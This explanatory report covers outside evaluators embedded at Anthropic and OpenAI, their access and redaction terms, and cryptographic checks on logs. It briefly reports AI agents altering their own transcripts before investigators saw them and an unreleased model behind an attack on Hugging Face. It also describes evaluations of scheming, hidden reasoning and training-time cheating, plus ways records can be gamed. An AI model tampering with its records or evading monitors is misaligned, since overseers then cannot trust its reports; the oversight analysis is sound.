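Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This access is more generous than a list of approved documents, because METR doesn't have to know in advance what to ask for. But if Anthropic keeps something from its own risk teams, METR probably won't see it either.

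METR staff had been working at Anthropic for about a month when Amodei made his pledge. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This amounted to nearly 140 person-days of work, compared with at most 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

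METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate relied heavily on an index that combines many test scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's older scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

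It was harder to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR guessed about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Such an estimate requires knowing how much computing power and how many people the company added over the same period, since these could also explain faster progress. Anthropic treats information about its compute as commercially sensitive, so an outsider with only published scores could not have estimated AI's share well. Readers can't retrace METR's reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (see "Who decides what evaluators may publish?").

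Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report give an idea of what extra access adds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under older terms. They had only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that AI could automate AI research. METR did this review as part of its work inside the company, and had extensive nonpublic data as well as the private report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The comparison is rough because the two sections covered different subjects, but internal data on how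 fast research is going bears directly on whether a company has crossed such a threshold.

METR also seems to have fairly free contact with staff. It had the 15 interviews, and its separate contract to investigate Anthropic's security incidents permits employees to share confidential information.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said on the day of the announcement that access was not enough. Reviewers also need expertise in the kind of system they are assessing, and inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

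Anthropic says that, to avoid conflicts of interest, evaluators should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its study of research speed, but it used free tokens from Anthropic for much of the data analysis, and its embedded team works on Anthropic's equipment. Anyone who works inside a company will depend on it operationally to some extent.

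### Four assessments at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a particular subject, and OpenAI provides the material it considers necessary for that subject rather than general access.

| Evaluator | Subject | Systems and records |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | At first, selected models (some unreleased), versions saved during training, training data, test results, and monitoring systems with the behaviour they flagged |
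| Goodfire | Problems that appear during training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions saved during that run, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, and documents arguing that the models are safe |

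Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three claims depend partly on the fourth, because not having caught a model subverting control is much less reassuring if models can hide their reasoning.

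METR's assessment covers only one training run, but METR can investigate it quite freely. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, so a model might learn to cheat at this stage. METR can set its own priorities, run versions of the model saved at different stages, and change its experiments as it learns more. The Hugging Face investigators could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model responsible for most of the attack. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitors.

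Goodfire has a different role, which is to study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor should disclose a possible sale as a conflict of interest.

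OpenAI has common protocols for the scheme that cover secure on-site work, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops someone from moving straight into a job that would create a conflict.

### Transluce's six weeks

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says that the lab's staff will work on-site for six weeks from early December, a period that includes Christmas and New Year.

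The team will have privileged access to a few models. At least one is for internal use only, and Transluce may not publish results about it. The team can also use some of its own tools and tests, and read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It will judge whether OpenAI's tests are broad enough and good enough to detect a model that deceives people or cheats to get a high score.

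Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This reporting is an improvement on the study of four companies earlier in the year, in which a company could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

OpenAI also has to approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing and supplies the devices and workspace, but Transluce and its staff take no payment. A company that approves individual assessors could in theory keep out the ones it finds difficult. It isn't clear from the published terms whether Transluce would disclose a rejection.

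According to Transluce, disputes go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent body under the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly only if that fails. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. This gives Transluce some of the access to the board that the open letter demanded, but mostly as a last resort. The committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. The announcement doesn't say whether either side can end the pilot early.

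Suppose the invented company had let in an evaluator on these terms. The evaluator would find the 31 discarded answers only if the company had selected that test for review and the transcripts included the discarded runs. If the transcripts left those runs out, the evaluator might notice that the company had run 1,000 prompts but supplied 969 transcripts, and could ask for the rest. If the company refused, the evaluator could tell the public. With employee-like access, the evaluator could look through the test files without asking and talk to whoever discarded the answers.

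Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI has not given its four outside evaluators enough access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that their access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. Apollo, one of the four, can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx.

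OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

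Mowshowitz welcomed the scheme because OpenAI did it voluntarily and all four evaluators were good choices. But he noted that the company presented it as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's much stronger promise. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was backing away from the promise, though he hoped the pilots would be a first step towards keeping it.

The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, but narrow access can still be deep. METR may learn more from running dozens of saved versions of a model than from reading thousands of staff messages. The main drawback of narrow access is that evaluators are unlikely to stumble on a problem that nobody had thought to include. For instance, an engineer's complaint to colleagues that a monitor keeps crashing might never appear in the records for an assessment of training. Von Arx made a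 similar point about interviews, saying that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, about five weeks before it announced the scheme, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to the company, an investigation found that the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information.

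The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

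Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to work with METR can still share something with it that company policy forbids sharing, and a company can enforce such a policy more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy, and to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

Whoever is right, other employees have a new reason to be careful, because three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, concerned contact with an evaluator. OpenAI's list of approved contacts could help the people on it, because they can talk to Apollo without guessing what the company permits. But it makes it hard for an employee who is not on the list to report something in confidence, because the company would learn about the approach before the evaluators had heard much.

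### Is METR a real check on Anthropic?

Anthropic gives METR much broader access than OpenAI gives any of its four evaluators, but critics doubt that METR can do much with it. Gyges, writing a month before METR's access became official, argued that METR is not independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

The argument about independence relies on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

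METR's strongest reply is that in November it published a statement that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold and disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its friends would probably have left out both. But social ties could have subtler effects, such as on which questions METR pursues or how it words a criticism. METR's study of four companies showed that the need for good relations can also keep minor criticisms out of a report.

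Gyges makes a stronger argument about staffing. METR spent 11 weeks mainly on one question and reached a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Six people could investigate a few such questions in a year, but they could not also read hundreds of millions of transcripts and check whether Anthropic was keeping all its commitments. AI can do some of the reading, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, though it made mistakes there. SecureBio and Accenture provide more people, but they have less access.

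The objection about authority has no good answer, and METR itself said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could end it. Amodei made the commitment so publicly that ending it would be embarrassing and would give outsiders reason to suspect the worst. That gives METR some protection, but less than a law would.

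### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, and Anthropic has likened METR's team to resident bank examiners. In the United States, federal regulators station examiners at the largest banks to read internal records and question staff throughout the year.

The comparison works well for the handling of secrets. Examiners see information that would be valuable to competitors and thieves, and regulators worry about losing it. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reports that US bank regulators plan to limit how they send and store the most sensitive material. One alternative is to review it at the bank. Regulators will also have to notify a bank within 72 hours if someone compromises its data. METR's two security incidents this year are a good reason for AI companies to do the same.

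Bank examiners have legal authority, but they can also get too close to the people they supervise. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Legal authority makes a large difference to what examiners can see. Federal law lets national bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and it makes corruptly obstructing an examination a crime. A bank can't approve the members of the team, decide which departments they visit or end the examination after six weeks. OpenAI's evaluators do work under limits like these, and METR's team at Anthropic depends on the company's continued consent.

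Taking money from a company under evaluation looks like a conflict of interest if the company can stop paying when it dislikes a finding. METR and Transluce refuse payment from AI companies for this reason. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its funding from fees on those banks, but the banks are required to pay them.

Examiners can also formally criticise a bank for what they find and escalate the matter if it doesn't respond, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice. These powers depend on regulators' willingness to use them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue formal criticism. METR can tell Anthropic and the public that it disagrees, but it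 can't order the company to change anything.

Finally, an examiner's full findings go to a public agency, even though the public sees few of them. METR's full findings on Anthropic have not gone to any public body that has openly asked for them. A committee of Britain's House of Commons requested the unredacted report on November 27. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for Anthropic on December 4 that the company could not provide it because the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding this information makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

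The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but said this did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A bank could not give its regulator the answer White gave the committee.

Anthropic seems to recognise that voluntary access is not enough. It aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The experts the European Commission can appoint under the AI Act would be much closer to bank examiners than METR is, but the Commission has not publicly used its power to demand employee-level access for them.

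## Who decides what evaluators may publish?

An embedded evaluator can read records the public will never see, so what everyone else learns depends on the publication terms in the evaluator's contract. Those terms may let the company block a report by withholding approval, edit its wording or conclusions, redact particular facts without changing the rest, or delay publication.

In practice these powers can have much the same effect. Suppose an evaluator writes that the invented company's model refused 98% of dangerous requests in the runs staff counted, and that staff had excluded 31 dangerous answers. If the company removes the mention of those 31 answers as confidential, the report now supports its announcement, even though the rest of the text is unchanged. The evaluator can prevent this only by telling readers that something important is missing. A delay can have the same effect as blocking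 the report if it lasts until the company has replaced the model.

### The terms in late 2026

METR has accepted different publication terms for different projects. OpenAI could have blocked METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the four companies in its spring study could withhold only their own nonpublic information.

Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, it can't veto or edit the reports METR's embedded team publishes, but it can redact them. When METR published its first large assessment under this arrangement, it said that Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. That power is very broad, because almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is nonpublic. EconoTimes described it more narrowly, as authority to remove "certain sensitive findings". According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic doesn't need METR's consent to redact. METR's work at the company ended on October 29 and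 the assessment came out a week later, so the redactions don't seem to have caused much delay.

OpenAI said in November that its four embedded evaluators would publish independently, but that it could redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce has published its terms in more detail. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the text in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

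OpenAI can block publication on one subject, the models it uses only internally, and Transluce can't publish any results about them. This rule would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce had found early signs of trouble in that model, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have learned of them, but the public would not have. Anthropic was less restrictive and let METR publish benchmark scores for unreleased models.

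### Promises and negotiations

In September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". On October 13, two days before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets. Its sources were two anonymous people familiar with the discussions.

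Both companies seem to have settled for less than they first asked for. Neither can rewrite an embedded evaluator's conclusions, so in that sense they have kept their promises. But both can still remove facts, and editorial control normally includes deciding what goes into a publication as well as how to word it.

It is less clear whether Anthropic kept the promise about key findings. In a post about its November assessment, METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the "key findings" that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic kept the promise if Amodei meant that METR could publish its overall verdict, but not if he meant the findings that led to it.

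### What a redaction statement tells readers

METR now puts a short statement about redactions at the top of its reports. Under the approach to transparency it published on October 14, METR accepted redactions from Anthropic in exchange for the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

When a redaction affects the evidence for METR's conclusions, METR can't simply state that the company removed nothing important. The statement on METR's study of four companies has a small qualification. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. METR's November review of Anthropic's August risk report says that the text describes every redaction that mattered. The statement on the assessment of research speed, published the same day,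 needed a much larger qualification because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

These statements would have helped with the invented company's 31 answers. Even if the company had removed that number, the evaluator could have written that its conclusion about the refusal rate depended on redacted information about excluded runs. Readers would then have had reason to distrust the 98%, even without knowing how many runs were excluded.

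A redaction statement can't make up for evidence the evaluator never received. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during the assessment, though METR got more access than it had expected. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the change, but there was no finding to redact. A company that wants to avoid an embarrassing result therefore has more to gain from restricting what the evaluator examines than from redacting its findings.

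### The assessment of November 5

For its assessment of research speed, METR had nearly three months to study Anthropic's internal training metrics, its forecasts and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, though it didn't ask to use those models. METR was free to publish its main conclusion, that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, but the published version includes much less evidence than METR saw.

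METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe. The table below lists these kinds alongside published material on the same questions.

| Question | What METR could publish | What METR could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | Scores on a combined index of benchmarks, including those of unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
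| What is causing it? | Comments from staff, informal polls, and METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how efficiently the company turns computing power into better models |
| Will it continue? | General statements about obstacles and early signs of more autonomous AI research | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

The published benchmark evidence is useful but not very precise. METR's main estimate is that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.

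The unreleased models' scores were probably the most valuable thing Anthropic allowed METR to publish. They make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

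The measures METR found most informative are not public, and some of the published evidence is weak. In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji to vote on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who can write code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run, and many of their extra experiments may lead nowhere.

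Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to develop AI faster. This is a plausible reason for removing estimates of algorithmic progress, because a rival that learned which part of training had recently become much more efficient would know where to look for its own improvements. It is less obvious why Anthropic had to remove every measure, since a rival would learn much less from a rounded figure for the company as a whole. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

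METR said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before the work, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Because METR could not publish most of its best evidence, readers have to rely on the colleague's review to judge whether the conflict affected the analysis.

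### Had research doubled in speed?

The companion review shows how much a public document's wording can leave out. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR could compare this statement with the private version.

According to Brinsa, the private report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

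The public statement was true. Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, and the company had reasons to think the true figure was lower still. But readers could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. The difference matters because METR thought the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A reader who believed research was 20% faster would have worried much less about that threshold than one who knew Anthropic's estimate was close to a doubling.

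METR's later estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, is also consistent with the August statement. The August statement was about the effect of AI, whereas METR's estimate covers every cause, including hiring. If the rate of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This calculation is rough because AI and extra staff can make each other more productive.

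Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, which presumably included the wording of its private report. Yet it let METR publish a passage showing that the company had been less certain in private than in public. If Anthropic had been redacting mainly to avoid embarrassment, this passage would have been an obvious one to remove.

### Should evaluators publish their evidence?

About six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, called for much more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods yet for judging whether people might lose control of an AI system, and that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. In Cotra's view, outsiders therefore need more evidence above all. They should be able to read an evaluator's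 report and form their own view, relying on the evaluator's honesty but not on its judgement about difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn in detail how their competitors handle problems such as monitoring, which they find hard to discuss privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees do, could help set safety standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

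The report on the Hugging Face attack, which Cotra helped write, came fairly close to this ideal. It included an appendix on methods, but not the investigators' prompts for the AI that read most of the transcripts. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as Cotra could, but nobody could say the same of the November assessment.

Alternatively, trusted evaluators could see everything and publish mainly their conclusions. Anthropic argues that it can't make all its safety information public, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", so even on Anthropic's account evaluators are supposed to publish evidence.

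Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. If the main danger is that AI is advancing too quickly, publishing information that helps other developers advance could increase that danger. White (2026), replying for Anthropic to the British parliamentary committee that asked for the full report, described the loss of verifiability as a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, answered that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic would remove the same facts to protect safety as to protect its competitive position, so the redactions can't show which motive mattered more.

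Accountants follow detailed rules, so investors who rely on an accountant's opinion without reading the invoices know roughly what the accountant checked and what a clean opinion means. AI evaluators have no comparable rules for measuring how much AI speeds up research. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Brinsa reports that METR's own team was not unanimous. This supports Cotra's view, because a verdict from one small team can't settle the matter when experts who have seen the evidence disagree.

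However, Cotra's first benefit depends on competitors learning from what evaluators publish, which Anthropic wants to prevent. Cotra has the better argument about safety evidence, because if one company finds a better way to catch misbehaving agents, its rivals should copy it. But evidence about research speed can show rivals how to speed up their own research, so Anthropic had a stronger case for secrecy in the November assessment than OpenAI would have had for redacting transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

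Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the existing ones worth accepting if METR could not otherwise have published the report. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A subpoena would let more people check METR's judgement without giving the details to rivals, though it would do little for the outside scientists Cotra wants to involve.

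### What readers can infer from a redacted report

Readers can be fairly confident that the conclusions in METR's assessment are METR's own, because Anthropic had no right to change them. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the report. A company usually deserves some credit for accepting a worrying finding about itself, but Anthropic's agreement counts for less because fast progress is also good news for investors. Reuters noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

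Whether readers should treat a redaction as a bad sign depends on what else the company would have removed. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some piece of evidence is embarrassing. If the company removes 90% of embarrassing evidence but also 80% of harmless evidence of the same kind, because rivals could use either, then the chance that a redacted item is embarrassing is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 22%

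The reader learns almost nothing from the redaction. But if the company removes only 10% of the harmless evidence, the chance rises to 69%. Most of the items Anthropic removed in November, such as estimates of algorithmic progress, are ones a company would want to keep from rivals whatever they showed, so their removal is poor evidence that Anthropic was hiding something shameful.

The redacted evidence may not make METR's case much stronger. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, and he may be right about the direction of the evidence. But the redacted evidence evidently did not let METR estimate the figure precisely. METR had seen everything and still would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Different analyses of the published benchmark scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, though the two ranges measure different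 kinds of uncertainty.

Redactions matter most for questions about the future. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's main conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell which ones METR considered or how close any of them might be. If progress later slows, outsiders won't know whether METR had examined the cause or missed it.

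Readers will also find it harder to update the estimate themselves. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. As this continues, outsiders will learn less from the public scores about how fast the models are improving, and they will need the internal measures that Anthropic removed more.

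## Can records be checked without revealing secrets?

Readers of METR's November assessment have to trust METR about the evidence Anthropic removed. With cryptography, outsiders can check some narrow facts without seeing anything secret, such as whether a log has changed since June or which model wrote a reply. These methods can't establish something as broad as how fast a company's research is going.

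### Logs that nobody can secretly change

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file, whether it holds one word or a model's full weights, into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

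If a company gives an outsider the hash of a log, it commits itself to that log without revealing it. An auditor who later examines the log can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches. But the auditor needs the whole log for this, which could contain millions of private conversations. A Merkle tree lets the company prove that one entry belongs to the log without showing the others.

For example, a company with a log of eight entries can hash each entry to get h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes, and repeats this to get two and finally one. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry, and it is all the company has to publish.

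Suppose an auditor wants to check entry 3. The company shows the entry along with three "sibling" hashes: h4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2 (h12), and the hash covering entries 5 to 8 (h5678). The auditor calculates h3 from the entry, and then

h34 = hash(h3, h4)

h1234 = hash(h12, h34)

root = hash(h1234, h5678)

If the result matches the published root, the log contained entry 3 in exactly this form when the company committed to it. To pass off a different entry, the company would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

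Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is just over a million. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes are 640 bytes. A log of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched this year would need a proof of 29 hashes.

The sibling hashes can leak information if the entries are easy to guess. If entry 4 can only be "refused" or "answered", an auditor who receives h4 can hash both words and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and revealing that number only when it shows the entry.

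Merkle trees already protect much of the web. A bank's website shows browsers that it belongs to the bank by presenting a certificate issued by one of many certificate authorities. In 2011 hackers broke into one authority, DigiNotar, and issued themselves certificates for Google's sites. In response, Google engineers proposed Certificate Transparency, a system that records certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees, so that website owners can look for certificates they never requested. It now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for the actions of AI agents.

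The operator of such a log regularly signs and publishes its root. Anyone can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new ones only at the end. Outsiders also need to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different auditors. A tree kept only on the company's computers gives much less protection. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes software that keeps a tamper-evident record of an AI system's policy decisions, but classes that record as local evidence, not a transparency log.

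### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that a record has not changed since the company committed to it, but the record could already have been false or incomplete by then. OpenAI's agents altered some of their own transcripts before the Hugging Face investigators saw them, and a hash taken after the changes would have matched the altered version. A sealed copy of Deep Blue's log could likewise have been false or incomplete when it was sealed.

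The invented company could also misuse a Merkle tree. If staff threw out the 31 dangerous answers and then built a tree from the other 969 runs, every entry would pass the auditor's check.

The company could instead commit before the test, by publishing the root of a numbered list of its 1,000 prompts and promising to account for every number. An auditor who later received 969 results would know that 31 were missing. But this wouldn't stop the company from running the whole test five times in private and committing only to the list that gave the best score. To rule that out, the auditor would need an independent count of the runs, for example from a cloud provider that bills the company for each one.

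Certificate Transparency handles missing records better. Major browsers reject most certificates that come without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is nearly useless to an attacker. AI companies could similarly attach to each reply a signed promise to log it, and customers' software could reject any reply without one. This would not expose discarded runs of internal tests, because nobody outside the company receives those replies.

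### Rerunning a random sample

To check whether entries were true when they were recorded, an auditor can run some of the recorded prompts through the same model with the same settings and compare the results with the recorded replies. The auditor must choose the entries at random after the company has committed to the log. Otherwise, the company could make sure that only the entries to be checked are accurate.

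Suppose staff falsified 1% of the entries. If the auditor reruns 300 and every rerun reveals whether the entry is false, the chance of missing all the false ones is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

This holds for a log of almost any size, so 300 reruns are about as informative for 481 million transcripts as for 100,000. But rare cheating is as hard to find as a model's rare failures. If staff falsified one entry in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 reruns. If they falsified only the ten most embarrassing entries in a million, 300 reruns would almost certainly miss them all.

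Random reruns would work quite well if the invented company had relabelled its 31 dangerous answers as refusals instead of discarding them. An auditor who reran 100 of the 1,000 entries would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 31. But reruns can't find discarded answers, because the auditor can only pick from entries still in the log.

### Why a rerun may not match

Reruns often differ from a company's records even when the company is honest. Chatbots usually choose each token at random, favoring more likely ones. The random numbers come from a sequence that depends on a starting number called the seed, so an auditor with the seed can reproduce them.

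The auditor or customer should also help choose the seed. If the company picks it alone, staff could keep trying seeds until the model refuses a dangerous prompt, then record only that run. The log would be accurate and every rerun would match, but the logged refusal rate would be higher than the model's true rate.

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even with randomness switched off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of a Qwen model produced 80 different outputs. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A difference this small can make the model choose a different token, which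 may change everything it writes afterwards.

The main cause of this variation is that servers process several users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions, so a reply can depend on how busy the server was. Many people blame the thousands of calculations a graphics chip (GPU) performs at once, which might finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this explanation is incomplete, because the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same answer every time. Engineers can write software that prevents batch size from affecting replies on a given type of chip, but large companies often use several types.

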